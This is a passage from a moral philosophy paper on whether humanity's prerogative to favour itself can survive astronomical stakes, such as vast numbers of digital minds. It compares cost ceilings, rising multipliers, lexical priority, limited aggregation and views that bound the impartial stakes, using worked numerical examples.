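A cost ceiling would protect almost nothing if it worked like Scheffler's test, which compares an option with every better one. Suppose that the ceiling, K, is 50 units per person and that humanity can hand over its resources in a hundred portions, each of which costs everyone 1 unit. Keeping everything fails the test when compared with handing over one portion, because the cost is far below 50 and the gain to others is enormous. Handing over one portion fails against handing over two for the same reason, and so on up to a hundred. Everyone therefore has to lose 100 units, even though no single step costs more than 1.

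The ceiling therefore has to limit the total loss, measured from a single starting point. Under such a ceiling, humanity must hand over fifty portions and may then stop.

The choice of starting point can matter as much as the size of K. In the logarithmic model of human welfare, a ceiling of 9.2 units lets each person keep one ten-thousandth of what she started with. If humanity starts with the whole universe, this is the share it gets under Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. Humanity could keep that share no matter how large the universe was or how efficiently other minds used resources, which no ordinary multiplier allows.

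But it is doubtful that humanity loses anything when others settle galaxies no human has reached. Suppose we instead measure losses from what people already have, say ten rations each. A year of life is then worth 3.3 units to them. They could lose that whole year without reaching a ceiling of 9.2, so the ceiling doesn't protect them.

A ceiling on losses therefore favors the rich over the poor. A defender who dislikes this could instead set a floor, so that nobody has to fall below a certain level of welfare. The fantastically good life that Bostrom and Shulman propose as a minimum for everyone would be a very high floor. A floor amounts to a ceiling on losses that differs from person to person, since each may have to lose whatever she has above the floor.

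### Multipliers that rise with the cost

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hurka also describes permissions that get stronger as the loss gets worse, an idea he credits to Tim Mulgan, Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer. For example, perhaps you may refuse to suffer a headache only if others would gain less than five times what you would lose, but may refuse to lose your legs or your life if they would gain less than twenty or thirty times what you would lose. Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raised a new objection to Scheffler's prerogative and proposed a replacement in which values, costs and reasons need not be proportional.

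Hurka thinks that a rising multiplier partly answers Frowe's worry that no single weight gives acceptable verdicts in every case. It helps with Noggle's pair of examples, in which a fixed multiplier of 10,000 let him keep both his guitar lessons and the one-dollar bottle of water that would have saved a stranger's burning car. Suppose instead that the multiplier rises in proportion to the cost, and that losing a dollar is one five-thousandth as bad for him as losing the lessons. The multiplier is then 10,000 for the lessons and 2 for the water, so he may take the lessons but must put out the fire.

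To see what happens when G is very large, we can find the largest cost morality could require for a given G, which is the cost C at which G = kC.

If k is constant, the limit is

C = G/k,

which grows in step with G.

If k rises in proportion to the cost, we can write k = aC, where a is a constant. Then G = aC², and the limit is

C = √(G/a).

A hundredfold increase in G now raises the limit only tenfold. (For very small costs this formula puts k below 1, which would require people to lose more than others gained. A workable version needs a minimum, but that makes no difference when the stakes are large.)

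A third possibility is that k rises without limit as the cost approaches K:

k = k₀/(1 − C/K),

where k₀ is the multiplier for very small costs. Setting G equal to kC gives G(1 − C/K) = k₀C, and solving for C gives

C = GK/(k₀K + G).

The limit is close to K when G is much larger than k₀K, but it never reaches K. If k₀ is 10 and K is 100, the limit is 50 units when G is 1,000 and about 99.9 units when G is a million.

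| Impartial stake (G) | Largest requirable cost if k = 10 | If k = C | If k = 10/(1 − C/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 50 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.9 |
| 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 1 million | Just under 100 |
| 10⁵² | 10⁵¹ | 10²⁶ | Just under 100 |

The square root in the middle case gives humanity considerable protection, provided that we treat its loss as one very large cost. Suppose the multiplier is Hurka's figure of 30 for a single life and rises in proportion to the number of lives. One person would still have to die to save 31 strangers, but the multiplier for eight billion lives would be 240 billion, so humanity could refuse to die out unless more than about 1.9 × 10²¹ others would live. That threshold is above Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ lives but below his estimate of 10³² lives for biological humans across reachable space.

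Raising the constant a enough to protect humanity even on the larger estimates brings back the problem with very high multipliers. Suppose the multiplier is 10²⁰ for one's own life and falls in proportion for smaller costs. Someone could refuse to take a one-in-112,000 risk of death to save eight billion people. That verdict is still appalling, although a fixed multiplier of 10²⁰ would let her refuse a far smaller risk.

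Any multiplier that stays finite, even if it rises with the sacrifice, sets a finite limit for each sacrifice, and a large enough G exceeds that limit. Protection lasts however large G gets only if the multiplier becomes infinite at some finite level of sacrifice. Such a multiplier is a ceiling on sacrifice that people approach gradually.

In practice, a multiplier that rises fast enough could be nearly as good as a cost ceiling. If k starts at 10 and doubles with every 10 units of cost, the largest cost a person can be required to bear is about 100 units when G is a million and only about 1,600 when G is 10⁵². Someone whose death would cost her 2,000 units could refuse to die even for 10⁵² lives as good as her own. But her multiplier at that cost is above 10⁶¹, and a person who accepts that number has little reason to object to an infinite multiplier.

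### The jump at K

Pummer (Oxford University Press, 2022) says that you must give up an hour to save a life but needn't give up a decade, and asks where the cut-off lies. Every multiplier k also has a cut-off, where the gain G equals k times the cost C. If the cost rises slightly above that point, a slightly larger gain restores the requirement, but no gain can restore it once the cost is above a ceiling.

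Suppose the ceiling is five years of a person's time. She must give up five years to save a million people, but may refuse to give up five years and a day to save a trillion. One extra day then seems to matter more than nearly a trillion lives.

Letting the multiplier rise smoothly as the cost approaches K softens this at moderate stakes. With k₀ at 10 and K at 100, raising the cost from 99 to 99.9 units raises the multiplier from 1,000 to 10,000, so a larger gain can still make up for the extra loss. This doesn't help at astronomical stakes. When G is 10²⁰, people must bear costs up to a quadrillionth of a unit below the ceiling and may refuse anything beyond that.

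A defender might say instead that the ceiling is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains, so no particular day makes the difference. Some philosophers give this answer to spectrum arguments, which reach a surprising conclusion through a long series of small trade-offs. Pummer argues against the analogy with heaps in *Sorites On What Matters* (2022). Vagueness doesn't remove the problem here. If five years is clearly below the ceiling and six years is clearly above it, then adding the sixth year makes it permissible to let a trillion people die, wherever in that year we place the ceiling.

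The best reply is that the objection misdescribes the choice. The agent is weighing five years and a day, not one day, against a trillion lives, because five years and a day is all that morality would ask of her, and the defender claims that nobody can demand that much. This reply does not remove the jump, and nothing could. Suppose there is a series of sacrifices, each slightly greater than the last and saving ten times as many people. Either morality can require every sacrifice in the series, however terrible, or at some step no increase in the good could justify requiring a slightly greater sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill report that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a similar choice for small probabilities. In a series of gambles, each with slightly worse odds and a much larger prize than the last, one must either keep preferring the next gamble until the chance of winning is minute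 or hold that at some step no prize makes up for slightly worse odds.

### Repeated sacrifices

Someone who walks past a long series of ponds, each with a child drowning in it, could spend her whole life on rescues that take an hour each. A ceiling on the cost of each rescue wouldn't help her, because an hour is far below any plausible K. Rising multipliers wouldn't help her either. If k = C, morality requires a single loss of 100 units only when others would gain more than 10,000, but it requires ten separate losses of 10 units when others would gain a little over 1,000 in all.

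So the ceiling has to apply to everything a person gives up over her lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that anyone who has reached such a limit may let a child drown rather than spend one more dollar. This is a strange and marginal case when the stakes are ordinary, but a single astronomical demand could take the whole population to the ceiling at once. People who had given up all that morality could require for the sake of distant galaxies would then owe nothing to the child next door.

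Pummer's treatment of repeated sacrifice avoids an abrupt stop. On his view, the more someone has sacrificed or will sacrifice over her life, the more good a further sacrifice must do before morality requires it. The smooth ceiling can express this. If C is what she has already given, one more small unit of sacrifice must do at least

k₀/(1 − C/K)²

units of good. This is the rate at which kC rises with C, so it makes no difference whether a sacrifice comes all at once or in many small parts. With k₀ at 10 and K at 100, the figure is 10 at the start, 40 after she has lost 50 units, and 1,000 after she has lost 90.

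If a child's life is worth 500 units and a dollar costs the agent a thousandth of a unit, she must keep making one-dollar rescues until she has lost about 99.5 units. This is much better than a fixed stopping point. But if she has already made the sacrifice required when G is 10²⁰, the figure has risen to 10³⁵, and she may again keep her dollar rather than save a child.

Hurka's entry says the strengthening should have limits, so that however much you have sacrificed, you should still have to save a life if it only means dirtying your clothes. This is very plausible, but it conflicts with a strict lifetime ceiling if the opportunities never run out. At a thousandth of a unit each, 100,000 rescues add up to 100 units of sacrifice, and Hurka's limit still requires the next one. Few people will come across that many drowning children, but people who live among billions of digital minds, some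 of which will always need a little electricity to keep running, might have 100,000 opportunities in a week.

A defender's best option is probably to divide the units, with a ceiling of, say, 80 for large projects for the good of the world and the other 20 reserved for emergencies. One enormous project could then no longer excuse people from every ordinary rescue. But enough emergencies would use up the 20 units too, and the defender would then have to choose between Hurka's limit and the ceiling.

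The entry also suggests that past selfishness can weaken the permission to favour oneself. Someone who has repeatedly and wrongly favoured herself may have to help when others would gain only nine times what she would lose, rather than the usual ten. But no amount of past selfishness should oblige her to die for two strangers. If the idea extends to groups, a civilisation that has long ignored everyone else would have a weaker claim to its resources than one that has shared them.

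A cost ceiling also raises a question of timing. In the same post for Oxford University Press, Pummer considers a requirement to spend at least roughly 10 per cent of one's lifetime resources on helping distant strangers. He doubts that this obliges anyone to spend the first years of adult life saving people, with breaks only for food and sleep, until she reaches 10 per cent. The same question arises for humanity over a much longer period. If one ceiling covers all of human history, a single generation could bear the whole sacrifice and leave its successors owing nothing. If each generation has its own ceiling, the demands start again with each generation, and there is no limit on what humanity gives up in total.

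### Small chances of a large loss

People often don't know what a sacrifice will cost them. Suppose dying would cost someone 500 units and K is 100. If C is her expected loss, a 20 per cent risk of death costs 100 units. She may refuse any greater risk, but when enough is at stake she must accept almost any smaller one.

Ceilings handle the cases that counted against very large multipliers well. With k₀ at 10, the smooth ceiling requires an agent to accept a risk of up to about 7 per cent to save one stranger who is as well off as she is, and up to nearly 20 per cent to save eight billion. It therefore doesn't permit her to let the world die to make a trip to the supermarket safer.

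The ceiling doesn't protect her against repeated risks. Ten separate 19 per cent risks of death each fall below it, but together they leave her only a 12 per cent chance of surviving. Capping the total of her *actual* losses over her lifetime wouldn't protect her either, because that total would stay at zero until one of the risks killed her.

She would excuse far too much if she said that any chance of a loss greater than K puts the whole risk above the ceiling. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying from a 500-mile drive, or a 35-mile bicycle ride, at about one in a million. If such a small chance of death were treated like certain death, nobody would have to drive 500 miles to save a city.

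The more promising reply is to add up expected losses over a lifetime. The drive then uses up 0.0005 of her 100 units, and she would reach the ceiling only after 200,000 such drives, which together carry about an 18 per cent chance of death. A single 19 per cent risk of death would use up 95 units, so she could refuse nearly all further danger even if she had come through unharmed. We think much the same about a soldier who returns unharmed from a dangerous tour, who has done her share even though she was lucky, so this result is less odd than it may sound.

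This reply has a harsher consequence for a whole population. Suppose others will live only if humanity holds a lottery in which 19 per cent of people die. Everyone's expected loss is 95 units, which is below the ceiling, so nobody may cite it. Yet about 1.5 billion people are certain to lose five times as much as it allows. We could instead count actual losses after the draw, but then the ceiling would also rule out very small risks when enough people run them. If eight billion people each ran a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 would die. Counting expected losses seems better, but a defender then needs another way to object to the lottery.

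### A ceiling for each person or for humanity

One way to justify refusing the lottery is to put a ceiling on the total loss humanity can be required to bear, say a billion lives. But that ceiling would still permit a demand that 900 million people die, and it would not protect any of them individually. A ceiling for each person would protect individuals directly, so it matters whether K applies to each person or to humanity as a whole.

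Personal ceilings have a major advantage in collective decisions because they still protect a voter who is one of eight billion, when her personal multiplier hardly mattered. If a transfer of resources would cost her more than K, she may vote against it however much everyone else would gain. If it would cost everyone more than K, everyone may vote against it, and humanity needs no prerogative of its own. This holds even when the transfer does good only if everyone takes part, a case in which adding up personal multipliers failed.

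But humanity could also die out without anyone losing very much. Suppose that everyone now alive could have a long and comfortable life, on condition that they had no children and left everything to digital minds. Under personal ceilings, anyone who would lose less than K from childlessness and human extinction combined would not be entitled to refuse. Some people would lose more than K, since having children matters enormously to them. They could refuse for themselves, but the others could not refuse on their behalf.

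It is harder to decide where to set K for one person. Personal ceilings protect people from extinction by violence or starvation only if dying costs more than K. But then any individual may refuse to die, even if her death would save the other eight billion people on Earth. Most people who accept prerogatives would find that monstrous. If K is set higher, so that only something like death by torture exceeds it, she must die to save them, which is the right result. But each of the eight billion must then also die if enough others would live, so humanity has no protection either.

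A ceiling on what a group must sacrifice lets a defender say that one person must die to save eight billion, but that humanity needn't die out so that 10¹⁶ others can live. But such a ceiling needs a justification beyond the number of deaths, since a thousand unrelated people don't gain a special permission just because they are counted together. The best justification is that some goods belong to a people as a whole, such as its languages, institutions and control over its own future, and these end when that people ceases to exist.

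That reply fits a suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that costs include limits on a person's freedom to decide the main course of her life, even when she would be just as well off. If this extends to groups, humanity could object to losing its self-government as well as its resources. C would then measure more than welfare, and a defender would have to say how much self-government counts towards K.

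A defender can use both ceilings, with a very high one for each person and another for the survival of a people. But other peoples would have the same protection. If digital minds had languages, institutions and a future of their own, they too could refuse to die out for our sake. When only one of the two peoples can survive, the one that already holds the resources is permitted to keep them, even if it has eight billion members and the other has 10¹⁶.

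## Lexical priority and limits on adding up claims

Once the favoured party's loss exceeds a set ceiling, the multiplier on that party's interests is infinite. This is an example of lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of one consideration can outweigh any amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

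Philosophers have defended many priorities of this kind, and three could help decide whether humanity may favour itself. One concerns value, where some goods may be *superior*, meaning better than any amount of lesser goods. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) cites Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

*Limited aggregation* is the view that, in deciding what we ought to do, we may not add up many small claims to outweigh one much larger claim, though we may add up claims of similar size. Someone who accepts it can agree that helping the many would do more good in total, but deny that this settles whom we should help.

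The remaining proposal sets the multiplier k at infinity for everything the favoured party cares about, which makes that party's interests outrank everyone else's. It is the only prerogative among these proposals, because superior goods and limited aggregation apply equally to a third party with nothing to gain or lose.

### Transmitter Room

T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* contains the best-known example used to support limited aggregation. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful shocks. To free him, we must interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we ought to free him now, however many viewers this would annoy.

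A fixed multiplier can't support that verdict. Suppose Jones can reach the switch himself, he would lose 100 units of welfare by waiting, and each viewer would lose a hundredth of a unit if he cut the broadcast. If k is 10, he may cut it only if there are at most 100,000 viewers. Under limited aggregation, the size of the audience doesn't matter, because no viewer has a claim remotely as strong as his.

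Mogensen uses the Jones case to argue against the principle that permissions and prohibitions lapse once the impartial stakes are high. He assumes that goodness is *Archimedean*, meaning that enough units of any good are worth more than one unit of any other. A large enough audience then makes the stakes as high as we like, yet we still ought to free Jones. His argument works even if we are only permitted to free him. One could save the principle by calling the stakes "high" only when they outweigh everything else, but then it would be true by definition and could not guide action.

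He was criticizing an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. The principle in the later version is narrower, but it also seems to require leaving Jones where he is, because a rescuer who lets the match run gives up nothing and breaks no obvious prohibition. To avoid this, Greaves and MacAskill would have to treat the duty to rescue him as a serious constraint, or add that the stakes must consist of claims large enough to compete with his.

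### The spectrum argument

Someone who accepts the verdict about Jones might explain it by saying that relief from agony is a superior good. Freeing him would then produce the better outcome, so the case would not count against the principle. Mogensen replies with a spectrum argument from Alastair Norcross and Larry Temkin.

Suppose we could help either Jones or two people whose pain is only 10 per cent milder. Helping the two seems better. Helping four people whose pain is 10 per cent milder again seems better still, and so on. If Jones's pain counts as 100 units, then after 88 steps there are about 3 × 10²⁶ people, each suffering less than a hundredth of a unit, which is about as bad as missing the end of a football match. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then sparing all those viewers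 is better than freeing Jones.

Anyone who still thinks that relief from agony is a superior good must reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Some philosophers, including Temkin, deny that it is, but most find this very hard to believe.

The same argument is a problem for one defence of Bostrom's galaxy reserve. If friendship, music and love are superior to any quantity of simple pleasure, a galaxy of flourishing humans could be better than a universe of hedonium, and we would need no prerogative to keep it. But we could degrade these goods a little at a time while multiplying the number of beings who enjoy them, until we reached simple pleasure. The defence also works only if the other minds lack the superior goods. If they composed better music than Mozart, then by the same ranking it would be better to give them the galaxy.

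A spectrum argument about what we *ought to do* looks just as strong. At each step, surely we ought to help the larger group, so why doesn't it follow that we ought to leave Jones for the sake of the viewers? Mogensen's answer is that "ought to do this rather than that" need not be transitive. He gives an example from Johann Frick, based on one by Frances Kamm:

1. You ought to divert a runaway train away from five people, although it will kill one person on the other track, rather than let it kill the five.
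2. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path, even if she would survive with a life barely worth living.
3. If the person you could push is the one on the other track, it is false that you ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

Prerogatives produce similar failures. Mogensen points out that you may break a lunch appointment to save someone at the risk of your life, and you may play video games instead of risking your life to save them, but you may not break the appointment to play video games.

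These examples show that the inference can fail, but not that it fails for Jones. In the train case, it fails because the objection to pushing someone disappears when the alternative is to kill her. Defenders of limited aggregation have a comparable explanation. They hold that a claim counts only against claims of similar size, so the claims that count change from one comparison to the next.

That explanation blocks the argument, but it makes choices among several options harder. Suppose that claims count only against claims up to ten times their size, and that we can help Jones, who would lose 100 units, or 1,000 people who would lose 20 each, or a billion people who would lose 3 each. We ought to help the thousand rather than Jones, and the billion rather than the thousand, but Jones rather than the billion, so whichever option we choose, we ought to have chosen another. Defenders therefore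 need a further rule for choices among three or more options. A population that can divide its resources in countless ways will nearly always face such choices.

### Small chances for many people

Believers in limited aggregation must say when a claim is too small to count against a larger one. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) draws on Alex Voorhoeve's answer, which appeals to prerogatives. A smaller claim counts against a larger one only if a person would be permitted to refuse the smaller loss even when accepting it would spare someone else the larger one. No one may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against lives.

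If a person may refuse to lose x units when someone else would gain at most kx, where k is the multiplier, then a loss of x counts against a loss of y only when x is at least y/k. The smallest loss that counts is a tenth of y when k is 10 and a millionth of y when k is a million, and an infinite k excludes nothing. So the more people may favour themselves, the smaller the claims that can add up against a large one. Anyone who wants to combine limited aggregation with a huge multiplier needs a different account of which claims count.

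Curran applies the test to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives, which is 40 more than the treatment.

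One can assess the claims *ex ante*, by asking how Arthur's choice changes each known person's prospects. Each patient would gain almost a whole life, while each citizen's risk of death would fall by one in two million. Curran thinks a person must accept a tiny risk of being hit by a car to save a choking child, so the citizens' claims don't count. On Voorhoeve's test, they would count only if k were at least two million.

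Others assess claims *ex post*, by considering the harms people would suffer in each possible outcome and discounting each harm by its probability. If every citizen faced a separate risk, Arthur could be confident that the research would prevent about 50 deaths, and he ought to fund it. But the risk is shared, so either nobody dies or all 100 million do, and the research almost certainly makes no difference. Arthur can't tell the patients that someone else would die if he saved them. Curran therefore gives each citizen's claim the discounted weight of one two-millionth of a life, which is again too small to count.

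The result depends on the order of these operations. If Arthur first asked whether one death counts against another and only then discounted for probability, all 100 million claims would count and the research would win. Curran rejects that order using the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but put the only inhabitant of a remote island at a tiny risk from falling aircraft. If we compared her death with their convenience before discounting, we could never allow the flights.

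In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) adds a case in which the outcomes are certain. Lisa can spend a million dollars either to save one life now or to fund a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over several centuries. Limited aggregation requires her to save the life, even if the foundation would do more good.

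Heikkinen defends the ex ante approach with a choice between two vaccines for a million children. The first would leave 10,000 of them to die, and nobody can tell which children those would be. The second would protect everyone except 10,000 identifiable children with a certain gene, whom it would kill. An ex post assessment treats the vaccines alike because 10,000 children die either way. It seems much worse to choose the vaccine that is certain to kill particular children, and an ex ante assessment can explain why.

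Mogensen objects that nobody should put the life of one identified person above any number of statistical lives. We couldn't justify treating one dying patient instead of vaccinating a population if the vaccine would save billions of people. Heikkinen accepts this, and follows Frick in holding that the strongest individual claim is only part of what makes an act right. In the example of AI research, Heikkinen therefore assumes that the research's expected value isn't overwhelmingly greater than that of helping poor households. That assumption is false at astronomical stakes, so even a supporter of limited aggregation may have to favour the research.

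Curran's reasoning would also count against many precautions that governments take against natural disasters, so she doesn't treat her result as a simple victory over longtermism. She still thinks a plausible theory should at least permit people to reduce such risks and should forbid letting a man die to keep a train on time, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

### Voting and military service

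Greaves and MacAskill reply that limited aggregation would excuse people from obvious duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other particular person's prospects, as could someone deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce her carbon emissions. At least some of these people are obliged to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the size of the total stakes is the most natural explanation. They concede in a note that nobody in these examples gives up a chance to save identified people.

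Heikkinen explains that under limited aggregation, small benefits still have value but can't outweigh a much larger claim. A person who votes usually gives up only an hour, so no such claim is at stake. If she could vote only by leaving someone to die, she should save the person. Heikkinen also sees a separate puzzle in these examples, about why each of us should contribute when no single contribution seems to matter. People who add up all claims face that puzzle too, and those who limit aggregation might solve it by appealing to a citizen's duty to vote.

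This is convincing about voting but less so about the soldier. He runs a serious risk of death, while his service slightly improves the prospects of each of millions of people. Each of their claims, taken alone, is much weaker than his. If he has a duty to fight, either many small benefits can together outweigh a large sacrifice, or he owes his service because of his ties to the community in danger.

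### What limited aggregation protects

Suppose that eight billion people must die so that 10⁵² digital minds can each enjoy one more minute of pleasure. If a minute is worth about one fifty-millionth of a life, the minds would gain the equivalent of 2 × 10⁴⁴ lives, and no reasonable multiplier would allow humanity to refuse a gain that large. Limited aggregation would allow humanity to refuse, even if there were a trillion times as many minds.

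This protection disappears if the digital minds would otherwise die. Each of them then has as strong a claim as each human, and limited aggregation lets equal claims add up. If saving eight billion humans would mean the deaths of 10¹⁶ digital minds, the view requires saving the digital minds instead.

A stricter view forbids adding up claims at all, so we must compare people one at a time and satisfy the strongest claim. When all claims are equally strong, this gives eight billion people as strong a case as 10¹⁶, but it also gives one person as strong a case as eight billion, so it is a strange way to protect humanity. If a single digital mind stood to lose slightly more by dying than any human would, we would have to save it and let everyone else die.

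Limited aggregation has a milder version of the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries might lose far more by dying than a human does. If a claim counts only against claims up to ten times its size, and one of these digital minds would lose as much as 1,000 humans, then no human's claim to be saved counts against its claim. We would have to let all eight billion people die to save it, although a proportional prerogative with a multiplier as low as 1 would permit humanity to refuse.

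The roles in Scanlon's case can also be reversed, with humanity as the television audience and a digital mind as Jones. Under limited aggregation, eight billion people must give up an evening's entertainment to save one digital life, and must do so again the next evening if another mind is in danger. The table compares these verdicts, valuing the hour at a ten-millionth of a life.

| What humans would lose | What others would lose instead | If k is 10 | On limited aggregation | If k is infinite |
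|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion lives | A minute's pleasure for each of 10⁵² minds | Humans must give way | Humans may refuse | Humans may refuse |
| Eight billion lives | 10¹⁶ lives like ours | Humans must give way | Humans must give way | Humans may refuse |
| Eight billion lives | One life worth 1,000 of ours | Humans may refuse | Humans must give way | Humans may refuse |
| An hour's entertainment for each of eight billion people | One life like ours | Humans may refuse | Humans must give way | Humans may refuse |

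All this assumes that the other minds already exist. Heikkinen thinks that bringing someone into existence benefits her less than freeing her from extreme poverty would. If a claim to be created is also much weaker than a claim not to be killed, limited aggregation could protect living humans from being killed to make room for new minds. It wouldn't protect humanity's long-term future in the same way. Heikkinen compares the species' survival to Lisa's foundation, because survival would give a moderate benefit to each of a huge number of people who don't yet exist. Once the present generation had lived out its lives, its successors would have no stronger claim to be created than digital minds would.

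### An infinite multiplier

Humanity may refuse in every row of the table only if the multiplier is infinite. In Mogensen's formula for ranking outcomes, V = u + S/k, the term for everyone else's welfare approaches zero as k grows. In the limit, the favoured party may rank outcomes by its own welfare alone, with the welfare of others at most breaking ties.

This proposal protects far too much. Parfit's man could keep his umbrella while any number of strangers died. Humanity could leave 10⁵² digital minds to die because saving them would make the night sky slightly less pretty. People would have to help only when helping required no sacrifice, and it almost always takes at least a little time or attention. Kagan required that a defence of prerogatives preserve some duties to help others, and this proposal would leave hardly any.

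The complaint is that, on this view, someone who let 10⁵² beings die for a prettier sky would have done nothing wrong. A defender could reply that decent people would save them anyway, but the view would still permit letting them die.

Humanity could also claim the infinite multiplier only against digital minds, so that people still had to help one another. The man would then have to give up his umbrella for a human stranger but could keep it even if a trillion digital minds died. If digital minds have welfare that counts morally, this rule treats them as if they had almost none, which is what invites the comparison with racial supremacy.

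### Priority for survival alone

A more attractive proposal gives lexical priority only to the favoured party's survival, or to basic needs such as food, shelter and freedom from agony. An ordinary test such as G ≤ kC applies to everything else.

This resembles a ceiling on lost welfare, except that the permission depends on the kind of interest at stake instead of the size of the loss. The two differ when survival is worth little. Under this proposal, someone with an hour to live could refuse to die a minute early to save eight billion people, whereas a ceiling would require the sacrifice. A defender could reply that only a substantial amount of further life counts as survival, but then the permission would depend on the size of the loss, which makes the proposal a ceiling.

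The importance of survival can't justify the proposal either. If survival is so important that it outranks every comfort, then the survival of 10¹⁶ digital minds is just as important, and there are more of them than humans. Treating survival as a superior good would make things worse for humanity, because the best outcome would be the one where the most beings survive. To refuse that outcome, humanity has to say that human survival outranks the survival of digital minds, which still applies an infinite multiplier, though to fewer interests.

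Narrowing the multiplier does remove the worst verdicts. A people that won't die for strangers is much easier to sympathise with than one that won't spoil its view for them. Defenders might justify the distinction by saying that others, however many, have no claim on a being's continued existence but may have one on its comforts. But digital minds could make the same argument, so the outcome would again depend on who already held the resources.

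Basic needs are harder to separate from other interests. An adequate diet leads to a pleasant one, and basic medicine to slightly better medicine, through steps as small as those between Jones and the viewers. Drawing a line at any of these steps produces the same sort of jump as a cost ceiling. Restricting the priority to survival gives a clearer boundary only in the rare cases where everyone knows who will live and who will die.

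### When survival is only at risk

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem of risk for people who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, such as killing an innocent person. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can save them only by shooting him. If he is doing it on purpose, he isn't innocent, but we can't be sure of his intent. We can't apply an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent to this case until we know how much certainty it requires.

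Huemer shows that the problem affects every lexical priority, and he considers three answers. The higher-priority consideration might take precedence whenever there is any chance that it is at stake, only when it is certain to be at stake, or only when the chance is above some threshold.

If any chance counts, the priority determines every decision. Huemer applies this answer to the view that great art is better than any amount of ordinary benefit. Since almost anyone given training and money has some minute chance of producing a masterpiece, the view would direct all charitable donations to art and none to the poor. Giving priority to humanity's survival has a similar result. Suppose that handing over a spare galaxy would remove a possible refuge and so raise the risk of human extinction by one in 10³⁰. The priority would then permit humanity to keep the galaxy even if 10⁴¹ others would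 die without it. Almost any resource might help in some conceivable emergency, so the priority would protect nearly everything humanity owned.

If the priority applies only when extinction is certain, it never applies, because no transfer of resources guarantees extinction. Humanity would then have to accept a 99.9 per cent risk of dying out whenever enough others would benefit.

Huemer argues that a threshold, though it seems more sensible, makes the verdict depend on how we divide up the choice. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away, and two struggling artists need $10,000 each. Each has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so you ought to support both. Huemer finds it unacceptable that two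 gifts could each be wrong separately but right together.

The same thing happens to humanity. Suppose the threshold is a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, and humanity could hand over its reserves in 100 portions, each adding a 0.09 per cent risk. Enough others would gain from each portion that humanity is not permitted to refuse it. After all 100, the chance that humanity dies out is about 8.6 per cent, even though humanity would have been permitted to refuse a single request for all the reserves.

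The threshold could instead apply to the total risk from everything humanity gives up. This stops a series of small demands from adding up to a large risk. But once humanity had accepted a total risk of 0.1 per cent, it could refuse to accept a further risk of one in 10³⁰ to save 10⁴¹ lives. Counting every chance was implausible because it allowed this same refusal. Humanity would also have to separate the risks it ran for others from those it ran for its own convenience. Otherwise it could use up its allowance on its own reckless projects and then owe others nothing.

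Dividing up the possible outcomes causes trouble even in a single choice. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the results of ignoring chances below a threshold unavoidably depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If a transfer would add a 0.04 per cent risk of extinction by plague, the same by war and the same by famine, each risk is below the threshold of 0.1 per cent, but the combined risk of extinction is above it. The obvious answer here is to add up all the ways humanity could die out. It is less obvious how to group the possibilities when the priority covers a range of basic needs, since people may lose some of them and keep others.

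Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend lexical priority by arguing that people who think a life outranks any number of headaches can deal with risk by using ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. One such view lets the total value of all minor pleasures approach a limit without reaching it. If human survival is worth 1 and the limit is 0.001, no number of minor pleasures justifies the certain loss of humanity, or even a risk of that loss above 0.1 per cent.

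Because we now weigh each choice by what it adds to the total, dividing up the reserves no longer lets others extract them one portion at a time. Once the first few portions have produced nearly all the value that minor pleasures can have together, another portion adds almost nothing and can't justify a further risk to humanity. But this also means that a pleasure matters less when many others already exist, even if those who enjoy them live in distant galaxies. That may be acceptable for minutes of entertainment, but to protect humanity against the claims of digital minds who would otherwise die, we would have to treat their lives the same way and hold that all 10⁵² of them together are worth less than the eight billion people now alive.

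## Views on which the impartial stakes are smaller or bounded

Humanity would not need a stronger permission if the impartial stake, G, could not grow so large. If G can never exceed some bound B, and C is humanity's own stake, any multiplier k of at least B/C preserves the permission, however many others there are. The bound has to be low to be useful. If C is eight billion lives and k is 10, B can be no more than 80 billion lives.

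### Happy lives that nobody has to create

Most of the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's largest estimate are those of beings who will exist only if someone creates them. According to the asymmetry, which many people accept, we have no moral reason to create someone just because she would be happy, but we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be full of suffering. In the version Mogensen discusses, adding a person with a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse, while adding a person with a life not worth living makes it worse. On this version, G is zero if humanity keeps a galaxy where others could have created trillions of happy digital minds, so even a multiplier of 1 permits humanity to keep it.

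But the asymmetry still gives suffering full weight. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after a short and terrible life, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. Mogensen points out that at this rate a future population of 10¹⁶ would include more than 30 billion cases. Preventing a quarter of them would spare nearly eight billion children, so a person with a multiplier of 10 could not permissibly refuse to die to prevent that many.

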